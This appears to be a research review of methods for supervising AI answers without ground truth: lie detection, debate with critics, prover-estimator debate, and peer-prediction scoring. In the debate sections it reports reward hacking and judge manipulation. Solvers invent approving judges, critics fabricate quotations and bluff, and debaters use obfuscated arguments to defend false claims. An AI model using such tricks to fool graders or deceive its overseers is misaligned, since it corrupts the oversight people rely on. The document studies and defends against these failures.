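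None of these experiments measured how well cross-examination catches grader manipulation. Measuring it would require a model that had learned to get better grades by giving false answers and defending them. The detection rates in *LM vs LM* are weak evidence of how often cross-examination would catch such a model, because its wrong answers would no longer be ordinary mistakes.

### Why lies are hard to label

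To measure how well any method detects lies, researchers need examples they know are lies and others they know are honest. An answer key can identify wrong answers, but it can't show which of them are lies, because that also depends on what the model believed.

Smith and colleagues describe several ways a label can be wrong. A false answer may be a reflex, as when an opossum plays dead and misleads a predator without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may likewise have learned only a response to the name. The model may also be writing fiction. In one widely used test, it plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but described its own posture and steady voice alongside the denial, as if writing a story.

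Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. A researcher might label "I am Qwen" a lie because Gemini gives its real name in other conversations, but it could be a sincere mistake.

Bad labels can make a detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose a test contains 100 honest answers and 100 labelled as lies, but the model believed what it said in 20 of the supposed lies. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 80. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of labelled lies flagged and the share of honest answers cleared, would be 90%. A detector that had learned nothing about lying and merely recognised false statements could flag all 100 and score 100%.

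In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to get better labels. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models and kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Some of these models believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When one of them translated the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it used feminine word forms, so the belief affected its behaviour as well as its reasoning.

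The table compares the detectors' median balanced accuracy on models that were only told to lie with their accuracy on the 13 trained models. A score of 0.50 is the same as guessing. Three of the methods use the model's internal signals or the probabilities it assigns to particular words, so they don't depend on the model admitting anything.

| Detector | Told to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
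| Asks "did you lie?" and reads internal signals at the reply | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and reads the probabilities of yes and no | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Reads internal signals during the original answer (Apollo probe) | 0.85 | 0.52 |

A judge that read the models' written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Such selection is hard to avoid, because researchers must detect a model's hidden belief to prove that it is lying, so the test set leaves out any lie that nobody can detect.

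The cut-off can matter as much as the labels. The Apollo probe's developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while raising a false alarm on 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found a fault in the code that set the cut-off, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

Results with follow-up questions also vary between models and tests. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes adding the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the reply "Yes" before reading a model's internal signals. This made little difference overall. With Llama models, it helped a lot on one set of questions and not at all on another. With Qwen models, it made detection somewhat worse.

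Researchers can vary the questions so that a detector doesn't depend on one stock phrase. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses thirteen kinds of question, including some that ask the model to commit to a consequence of what it said and some that come only after a change of subject. Variety should also make it harder for a model to learn a safe reply to each question. Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their models to evade the detectors, so even 0.65 may be optimistic for a model trained to do so.

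## A critic argues against the answer during training

Instead of cross-examining a model after it has answered, a developer can include a critic in training. The model then earns its reward only if the judge still believes its answer after reading the critic's case against it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method in 2018 and called it debate. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one, so that honest answers would win even if the judge was less capable than the debaters.

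At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested training with a critic in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a judge's verdicts serve as the reward, which gave the model being trained a strong incentive to fool the judge.

### Answer, critique and rebuttal

The model being trained was in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. The problems resembled those in a selective American mathematics contest for school students. On its own, the judge could solve about 66% of them. The model being trained started slightly below that but soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was weaker than the model it graded. Unlike the judges that accepted empty replies, this one was never given the correct answers.

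Kenton and colleagues compared three set-ups. In the simplest, a solver wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the second, a critic read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The third also let the solver write a rebuttal. The same model played solver and critic under different instructions, and training improved it in both roles at once. Each player could reason before writing, and nobody else saw that reasoning.

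The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, $r$, and the critic's was $1 - r$. A rebuttal earned the same reward as the solution it defended. Critiques and rebuttals had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and a player that exceeded it lost part of its reward.

In another run, the researchers used the answer key as the reward, which gave them an approximate upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

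### Measuring the judge against hidden labels

In the runs with a judge, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to measure how many solutions were right and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. For the second measurement they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of right answers the judge accepts, $TN$ the number of wrong answers it rejects, $FP$ the number of wrong answers it accepts and $FN$ the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right scores 0.

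Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Its MCC is about 0.69. Later in training, 70 answers are still right, but the judge now accepts 68 of them and 24 of the wrong ones. The solver's reward has risen from 69% to 92%, while the MCC has fallen to about 0.29. The judge's plain accuracy has fallen only from 87% to 74%, and accepting every answer would have given it 70%.

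The MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct answers, an error that a false-positive rate doesn't measure. Kenton and colleagues counted a falling MCC as reward hacking.

That definition is a little too broad, because an MCC can fall without any manipulation. As a solver improves, its remaining errors tend to be on the hardest problems, where the judge is also most likely to err. But this can't explain much of the result, because the solver improved at least as much when it faced a critic, and the MCC held up in that case.

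### Reward, reliability and accuracy over training

When the judge saw only the answer, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell steadily. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for many more training steps. The run rewarded by the answer key peaked at 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between the judge alone and the answer key.

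The gain of two percentage points is small, and it is based on three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with the answer key. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that the critic's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

Stability after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training. She sees only the reward, which keeps rising, so she needs a method that still works if she trains for too long.

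One weakness of the comparison is that slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player game stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning is probably not the whole explanation, because accuracy had levelled off by about 40% of the way through training. Neither side improved consistently after that point when the researchers matched solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other.

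### What each side learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to add passages in which an imaginary judge or critic approved of the solution. About 90% of its solutions had such passages by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One solution from late in training was to a problem about a secretary who types letters from a pile. During the day, her boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of the pile in order, and she types the top letter whenever she has time. By lunch, she has typed letter 8. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver assumed that she would type letter 9 first in the afternoon, so that the answer depended only on which of letters 1 to 7 remained, and it answered $2^7 = 128$.

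But the secretary may already have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after she has typed some of the others. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of $k + 1$ places in the order, or it may already be done. Adding up these possibilities over all the possible piles gives 704. The solution also contained a claim that the critic "can't find flaws" and a prediction of an "easy win", although this set-up had no critic. The real judge followed the same reasoning and accepted 128.

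A rewording test could expose the imaginary approval, but catching the mistake about letter 9 takes someone who looks for it.

The critic's reward encouraged it to look for mistakes. In one problem, the solver had to minimise a product. It found a lower limit for one of the quantities involved and assumed that the quantity could reach that limit. The critic pointed out, in fewer than 100 words, that at the limit an equation that needs three positive solutions has only one real solution. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. The solver's answer was about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97, so a rough plausibility check would not have exposed the error.

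Solvers that faced a critic did not develop the imaginary approval, though they still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic usually had instructions to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding earned it nothing. When it had no substantive objection, it quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether numbers had to be real. This occasionally won it a vote but seldom a majority. Critics instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way.

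### When the critic manipulates the judge

A critic can also win by fooling the judge. In early experiments without word limits, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. When the critic wins regardless of the answer, the solver gets no reward for being right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, although at 150 the critic turned to bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. However, a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

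Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge manipulation is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, who used a similar game and found that accuracy rose while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The problems in that experiment were easier, and the untrained model could already solve most of them. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells's team had to limit the model's reasoning.

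To find out what limited the critic, Kenton and colleagues trained it with the answer key against a fixed solver. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. So it could recognise errors but had trouble convincing the judge of the truth. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from.

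Several simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than grading one at a time. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the reward hacking eventually became more severe. Using a critic that did not learn alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic.

Another result helps explain why reward hacking spreads so readily. The researchers compared rewards on training problems with rewards on held-out ones, and found a much smaller gap with a judge than with the answer key. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap far more with the key. A trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on the next, whereas a mathematical technique may not. So a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

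### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The judge could hardly solve the problems itself any more, so it had to rely on what the players wrote.

The rebuttal had made no difference in preliminary runs with the normal judge, but it helped when the judge was weakened. The weakened judge's reliability held up best with critique and rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with neither, and accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge had with a critique alone.

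The critic's behaviour suggests why. It mostly bluffed against the weakened judge, inventing quotations from the solution, falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and writing in capitals. The judge was easily swayed. A rebuttal lets the solver say that a quotation is false. The solvers used capitals and accusations too, but the judge paid attention to the mathematics again. The researchers call this a tentative point in favour of longer debates, but admit that the players did not behave as they had hoped.

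Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. It obeyed at first, but training soon overrode the instruction, and peak accuracy was close to normal with or without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than hiding an error. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training. This made the judge less reliable, but the solver's accuracy rose about as much as before. Kenton and colleagues describe the test as mild because a model may give up an instruction more readily than a learned habit.

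### One objection does most of the work

If the rebuttal matters only for weak judges, most of the benefit must come from the critic's first statement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured this directly, without any training. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, the same model acting as a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The critic could agree, so it had no reason to invent objections.

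Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't get a high score by accepting everything. The table gives two gains in percentage points. The middle column shows the gain from giving the judge the critic's first statement along with the answer, rather than the answer alone. The last column shows the gain from a full exchange over a set-up in which the solver defends its answer unopposed.

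| Solver and critic, then judge | Critic's first statement | Full exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (logic) | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | +2.3 | −0.2 |

In the larger Qwen pair, for example, the judge scored 0.66 with the answer alone, 0.85 with the critic's first statement and 0.83 after the full exchange. In all three pairs where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later exchange on 94% to 99% of problems. Most of the improvement came from judges catching more wrong answers, which lowered their false-positive rates by 7 to 10 percentage points.

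In the two pairs where debate made no clear difference, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts and found that gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, as the model summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

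Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a second test with the larger Qwen pair suggests the same pattern. Replacing its judge with a model as strong as the critic reduced the full exchange's gain from 14.0 to 3.3 points, because the new judge did much better without help. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt also improved its performance without help, and the gain from debate fell to 7.3 points.

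These results fit those of Kenton and colleagues, who found that the rebuttal added nothing for a judge that could follow the mathematics. The weakened judge is the exception, probably because its critic had learned to bluff. The critics in Elasky's experiment had no such training, so their first statements left little for a rebuttal to correct. A developer who only wants to grade finished answers can therefore skip the long exchange, but one who trains the critic may still need the rebuttal.

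### Human judges with opinions of their own

People often come to a question with an opinion, and a debate has to overcome that opinion if it is wrong. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In another 448, a single copy argued for one side, chosen at random. The judges could ask questions.

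Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose by about 7 points after debate and fell by about 7 after advice. Sceptics became more accurate after both, and the difference between their two gains was too small to be conclusive.

Part of the gap arises because the adviser chose its side at random and so argued for a falsehood about half the time. When it argued for a falsehood, 51% of the judges who had been right switched to the wrong answer, and when it argued for the truth, 75% of the judges who had been wrong switched to the right one. Elasky and colleagues used a tougher comparison, advice from a model that argues for its own answer to the question.

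*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on less familiar scientific topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements. The researchers balanced the judges so that about half held a false general belief about the topic. After debate, the share of people who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After one-sided advice, it did not clearly change (51.3% to 48.8%).

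Debate corrected many people but didn't make them reliable judges, since guessing between two statements would give 50% accuracy. Combining several people's verdicts helped a little more. When small groups voted after the debate, with each vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

### AI judges with planted beliefs

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges starting beliefs by writing them into the instructions. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards its starting belief. When that belief was false, the model picked the true statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. When it was true, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. One-sided advice moved the model away from its starting belief, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% when the belief was false and lowering it from 92% to 75% when it was true.

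Results differed for other models. When given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Without a planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges that imitated particular people reached 78.5% after debate, better than the human judges. The title's claim about weaker AI models is therefore too broad.

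The planted beliefs are also a poor stand-in for real ones. Each judge had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its belief may have only been following the first instruction.

Having panels of AI judges vote brought no significant gain. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss the debate until they agreed lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority, and those who were right gave in more often than those who were wrong. Carro and colleagues found that discussion helped only in panels of seven judges drawn from different models, which is consistent with earlier evidence that similar judges share weaknesses.

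Neither of these studies trained the debaters to win, so the results may overstate how well the same judges would cope with debaters that had learned over a long training run what persuades them.

### A long argument whose flaw nobody can find

In all of these experiments, a capable critic had a fair chance of finding the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a situation where the critic has almost no chance. They had people debate physics puzzles, as part of the same project that led to the idea of questioning an earlier copy. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither knew where the mistake was. They call this an obfuscated argument.

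Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests prove that the number is not prime, so it must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, but nobody has found it. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It picks a dividing point $X$ such that the factor is about equally likely to lie on either side, and makes two claims:

- No factor lies below $X$.
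- No factor lies between $X$ and the square root.

One of these claims is false, but the critic cannot tell which without making progress towards factoring the number. If the critic picks one at random, the debater splits that range in the same way. After about a thousand splits, only one candidate is left. The judge can test it by division and will almost certainly find that it is not a factor, so the debater passes the only check that the judge could make.

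The honest side has its own long argument, a proof that the quick test is reliable. The dishonest debater can object that this proof must contain an error, although it can't say where. In both cases, the judge sees one side defend a long argument and the other claim it has a flaw they can't locate. Checking a few steps hardly helps. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random will find it only 2% of the time, and otherwise can't tell the flawed argument from a sound one.

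Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a careful judge, because the honest side could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They could find no such difference in the physics puzzles. They also give a general method for building these arguments. The debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong, then argues that the smaller claim supports the answer. After enough repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has many false claims to build on, and neither side knows which ones they are.

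Questioning an earlier copy of the debater doesn't help, because the copy can't find the flaw either. The earlier proofs that debate can settle very hard problems also provide little reassurance, since they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw.

A solver that wins with an obfuscated argument gets the full reward, so training would reinforce the wrong behaviour. An honest critic that can only say "there is an error somewhere" sounds like one that is bluffing. The contest problems that Kenton and colleagues used have short solutions, so their results provide little evidence about this danger. The danger would matter more for a research plan or a large piece of software, where the case for an answer may run to thousands of steps.

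### Asking the critic for probabilities

In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a way round the problem. The prover splits its claim into smaller ones, and the critic, now called the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The process repeats with that claim until it reaches something the judge can check.

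In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give each of the two claims a 50% chance. The number is prime only if both are true, so the prover's conclusion has at most a 50% chance. To do better, the prover would have to pick a claim and say whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. The prover doesn't know where the flaw is, so it can't win, although the same ignorance protected the false argument before.

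Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the probability of the conclusion by much. Suppose a conclusion rests on three independent experiments, any one of which would be enough, and each has a 90% chance of being sound. The chance that all three are unsound is 0.1%. Lowering each estimate to 89% raises that chance only to 0.13%, so the argument is stable.

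A long proof is not stable in this sense. If the estimator gives each of 1,000 necessary steps a 99.9% chance of holding, and errors in different steps are independent, the chance that they all hold is only about 37%. Even if every step is correct, the prover gains little by showing that one estimate should have been 100% instead of 99.9%. The conclusion looks doubtful even though the estimator has made no serious error on any step.

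The main criticism of prover-estimator debate is that it keeps the judge from accepting an obfuscated argument but may also leave a sound long argument without credit. Barnes and Christiano had described the difficulty of telling the two apart. A judge could get similar, though cruder, protection by refusing to trust any argument that looks too long and fragile. A full solution would recognise when a debater could find a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can do this with a proof that a primality test works, because they can quickly tell whether a proposed step is right.

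How much this matters depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better by relying on several independent lines of evidence. But a model may also give correct answers that it can't support with a stable argument. For example, a model that has learned a language only from large amounts of text may translate a sentence correctly but be unable to justify the translation step by step. The proof also shows only that a good strategy for the estimator exists, and training might not find it.

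## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts others

Debate works only if the judge can follow the argument, but a prediction market needs no such judge. Traders bet on whether an event will happen, and once the outcome is known, good forecasters make money and bad ones lose it. This penalises even forecasters whose answers are consistent but false, which arbitrage can't do. But the market can pay out only if somebody learns what happened. When the task is to compare two research proposals, for example, we may never find out which was better.

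Economists faced the same problem when they tried to reward people for honest reviews, because nobody else can know whether a customer enjoyed her meal. They developed schemes that compare each person's answer with other people's.

### Why paying for agreement fails

The obvious scheme, paying people when their reports match, encourages lying. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) explains why with an example in which half of all products are good. A good product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a bad one satisfies 45%. A dissatisfied buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the dissatisfied buyer is paid only for agreeing with the next one, she will say that she was satisfied.

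Their alternative, peer prediction, turns her report into a forecast of another buyer's report and pays her for the accuracy of that forecast. If she reports dissatisfaction, the system gives a 54% chance that the other buyer will report satisfaction. If she reports satisfaction, it gives 71%. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what the other buyer actually reported. A dissatisfied buyer who tells the truth can expect

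$$0.54 \ln 0.54 + 0.46 \ln 0.46 \approx -0.69,$$

and one who lies can expect

$$0.54 \ln 0.71 + 0.46 \ln 0.29 \approx -0.75.$$

The lie costs her money because it makes the system forecast 71% when she believes 54%, and a logarithmic score is highest on average when the forecast matches her belief. The scores are negative, but the system can add a constant to every payment without changing the incentive. She doesn't have to do the calculations as long as she trusts the system to do them properly.

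Honesty is her best choice only if the other buyers are honest. If everyone always reports satisfaction, the 71% forecast always comes true and each buyer scores −0.34. Honest buyers average about −0.63, so a group that agrees to praise everything does better. Miller and colleagues suggest making buyers fund each other's payments, so that they can't all gain from collusion. The system can also wait until the reports are in before choosing which ones to compare with each other.

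The scheme also fails if a rater knows something about the others that her report doesn't capture. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grants panel who knows enough computer science to guess what the computer scientists will think. She may score higher by shifting her report toward their view than by reporting her own. A language model might do the same if it knew which mistakes other models tend to make.

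### Surprisingly common answers

Peer prediction requires the system to know beforehand how likely each report is. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a method that doesn't, called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Respondents give their own answer and also predict what share of people will give each answer. An answer then earns

$$\ln \frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{predicted share}},$$

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions. Suppose respondents predict that 20% of researchers will call a method unsound. If 30% do, each of them earns ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If only 10% do, each loses about 0.69. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

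This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who dislikes a film will expect more people to dislike it than its fans expect. She therefore expects the average prediction, which includes the fans', to be too low, and her real opinion to be surprisingly common. The argument assumes that everyone started with the same beliefs and their opinions differ only because of what they have seen since.

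Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method on people, mainly by asking them which items they recognised. Some items were made up, so anyone who claimed to recognise one was wrong. This gave the researchers an answer key for some of the questions, even though the questions were about what was in people's own minds.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists about their own conduct. Incentives for honesty increased admissions, especially of practices that respondents considered harder to defend. Nobody could check the individual confessions, but psychologists have little reason to confess to things they haven't done, so the extra admissions were probably true.

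### A market that pays out on its last forecast

The closest thing to a prediction market without an outcome is a self-resolving market, which Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) designed in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast, $r$, then takes the place of the outcome. A trader who moved the forecast from $q$ to $q'$ earns

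$$r \ln \frac{q'}{q} + (1-r) \ln \frac{1-q'}{1-q}.$$

A forecaster who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns about 0.17 if the last forecast is 80%. She loses about the same amount if the last forecast is 40%.

The last trader has seen more information than anyone else, which is why her forecast can stand in for the truth. But a trader just before her could try to mislead her. The last few traders therefore get a flat fee, and everyone else has at least $k$ later traders, each with fresh evidence, to dilute her influence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between what a trader believes and what she expects the last forecast to be is at most

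$$\frac{1-2\eta}{4\eta(1-\eta)}\,(1-\delta)^k.$$

Here $\eta$ is the lowest probability that any piece of evidence can have, and $\delta$ measures how much each trader's evidence helps to tell a true claim from a false one, from 0 (useless) to 1 (decisive). With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, keeping the gap below one percentage point takes 52 later traders. Raising $\delta$ to 0.3 reduces that number to 16.

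If everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody changes it and everyone earns zero, which is less than they would expect to earn by being honest. This is an improvement on the case where buyers gained by praising everything. The proof still requires traders to start with the same beliefs and to have evidence that is independent given the truth. Language models trained on much the same text would often violate the second condition, because they would make the same errors.

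*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) raises the related worry that two groups with different starting beliefs might dismiss each other as fools and keep pushing the forecast back and forth. The random closing time, which is meant to stop the last trader from exploiting her position, would then determine which group gets paid.

Srinivasan and colleagues left experiments to future work, and there is little other evidence. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders based on the final prices instead. Those prices later turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected payment to depend on the replications, so this is not evidence for self-resolving markets.

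A price also doesn't show the reasons behind it. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market in which traders submit their evidence as well, and lists evaluating language models as one use. But if that evidence also determines the payouts, a trader's forecast depends partly on what she plans to submit.

### A small model as the predictor

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability that one participant would write the answer it did. It makes this estimate twice, with and without seeing a different participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert saw earns the gain in log probability:

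$$\text{score} = \ln \Pr(\text{target answer} \mid \text{source answer}) - \ln \Pr(\text{target answer}).$$

The source is the participant being scored, and the target is the participant whose answer the expert predicts. If the source's answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the source earns ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the source loses ln 2, or about 0.69. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score combines all of its turns as source. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer or require the expert to judge whether an answer is right.

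The researchers showed the expert three earlier questions with answers from two students called Alice and Bob. They then gave it a fourth question with Alice's answer and measured the probability it assigned to the exact text of Bob's answer. For comparison, they repeated this without Alice. Bob's earlier answers appeared both times, so the expert could learn his writing style either way, and Alice earned little credit for revealing it.

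The answers included written reasoning and were typically several hundred words long, so the reasoning counts for much more than the final answer. This suits a developer who cares about the quality of the argument, but a solution with one wrong step near the end could still score well.

Good answers should score higher because knowing the right answer helps a person predict other people's mistakes. A student who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a student who fell for the trick has little idea what a correct solution looks like.

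### What the honesty theorem assumes

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if all the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. Their main assumption is that all participants and experts share prior beliefs about which answers people will give and how those answers are related.

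Under that assumption, an honest participant's expected score for each comparison is the mutual information between the two answers, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Altering one's own answer cannot add information about someone else's, so it can lower the expected score but not raise it.

Suppose a question has two equally common answers, yes and no, and honest participants agree 80% of the time. When the expert sees one answer, it gives the same answer from the other participant an 80% chance instead of 50%. An honest participant then earns on average

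$$0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.19.$$

If one participant always reports the opposite of what it believes while the others are honest, it will agree with them only 20% of the time and score −0.64 on average. If everyone reports the opposite, they will agree 80% of the time, just as they do when everyone is honest, and each will score 0.19 on average. By the theorem, no equilibrium scores higher than honest reporting, but this one scores the same.

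An honest answer can also be wrong. The theorem concerns participants that report what they believe, and if they all believe the same falsehood, they are being honest when they report it.

An expert can be "weak" in the sense that it can't solve the problem, but the theorem requires it to predict exactly how one answer changes the probability of another. A small language model probably can't do this. It may fail to account for the fact that a correct solution makes a particular mistake more predictable, and simply predict that Bob's answer will resemble Alice's. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small model will work, and the case for using one rests on the experiments.

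Qiu and colleagues also prove a version in which participants and experts have different prior beliefs, as long as they all come from the same population. This version requires a large pool. Suppose that one answer can change the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and that two models' estimates for the same answer differ by at most the same factor. With four possible answers, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts as the number needed to ensure, with 95% probability, that lying gains no more than 0.1. Smaller pools may work, but the proof doesn't cover them.

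### Undoing training in deception

To test the method as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues first lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The paired answers came from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about one sixtieth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B.

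This recovered most of the lost accuracy. The dataset had about 37,000 questions in 85 subjects, from mathematics to law, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the result. When they had a judge grade the answers instead, the model recovered less of it, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The result is striking because a model with 0.135 billion parameters stores very little knowledge. But Qiu and colleagues go too far in taking it as evidence that peer prediction is robust to optimisation. They scored all the pairs before training began, so the model being trained could not try new answers on the expert and learn which ones the expert overrated. In the experiments by Lyu, Wang and Kenton, the models that learned to exploit their judges could do this at every step. Also, three of the four copies that supplied the answers to Qiu and colleagues' expert were honest.

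A model trained with the expert in the loop might discover the yes-man's trick of describing the answers that other models usually give, which would help the expert predict them without improving the model's own answer. The honesty theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only changes to a participant's own answer, and this trick relies on extra knowledge about the others.

### Judges fooled by larger models

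Qiu and colleagues then used the scores to identify deceptive answers without any training. The participants were copies of one model, some told to be informative and others told to give false but extremely convincing answers. A judge that graded these answers from 1 to 10 did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally improved as the size gap widened.

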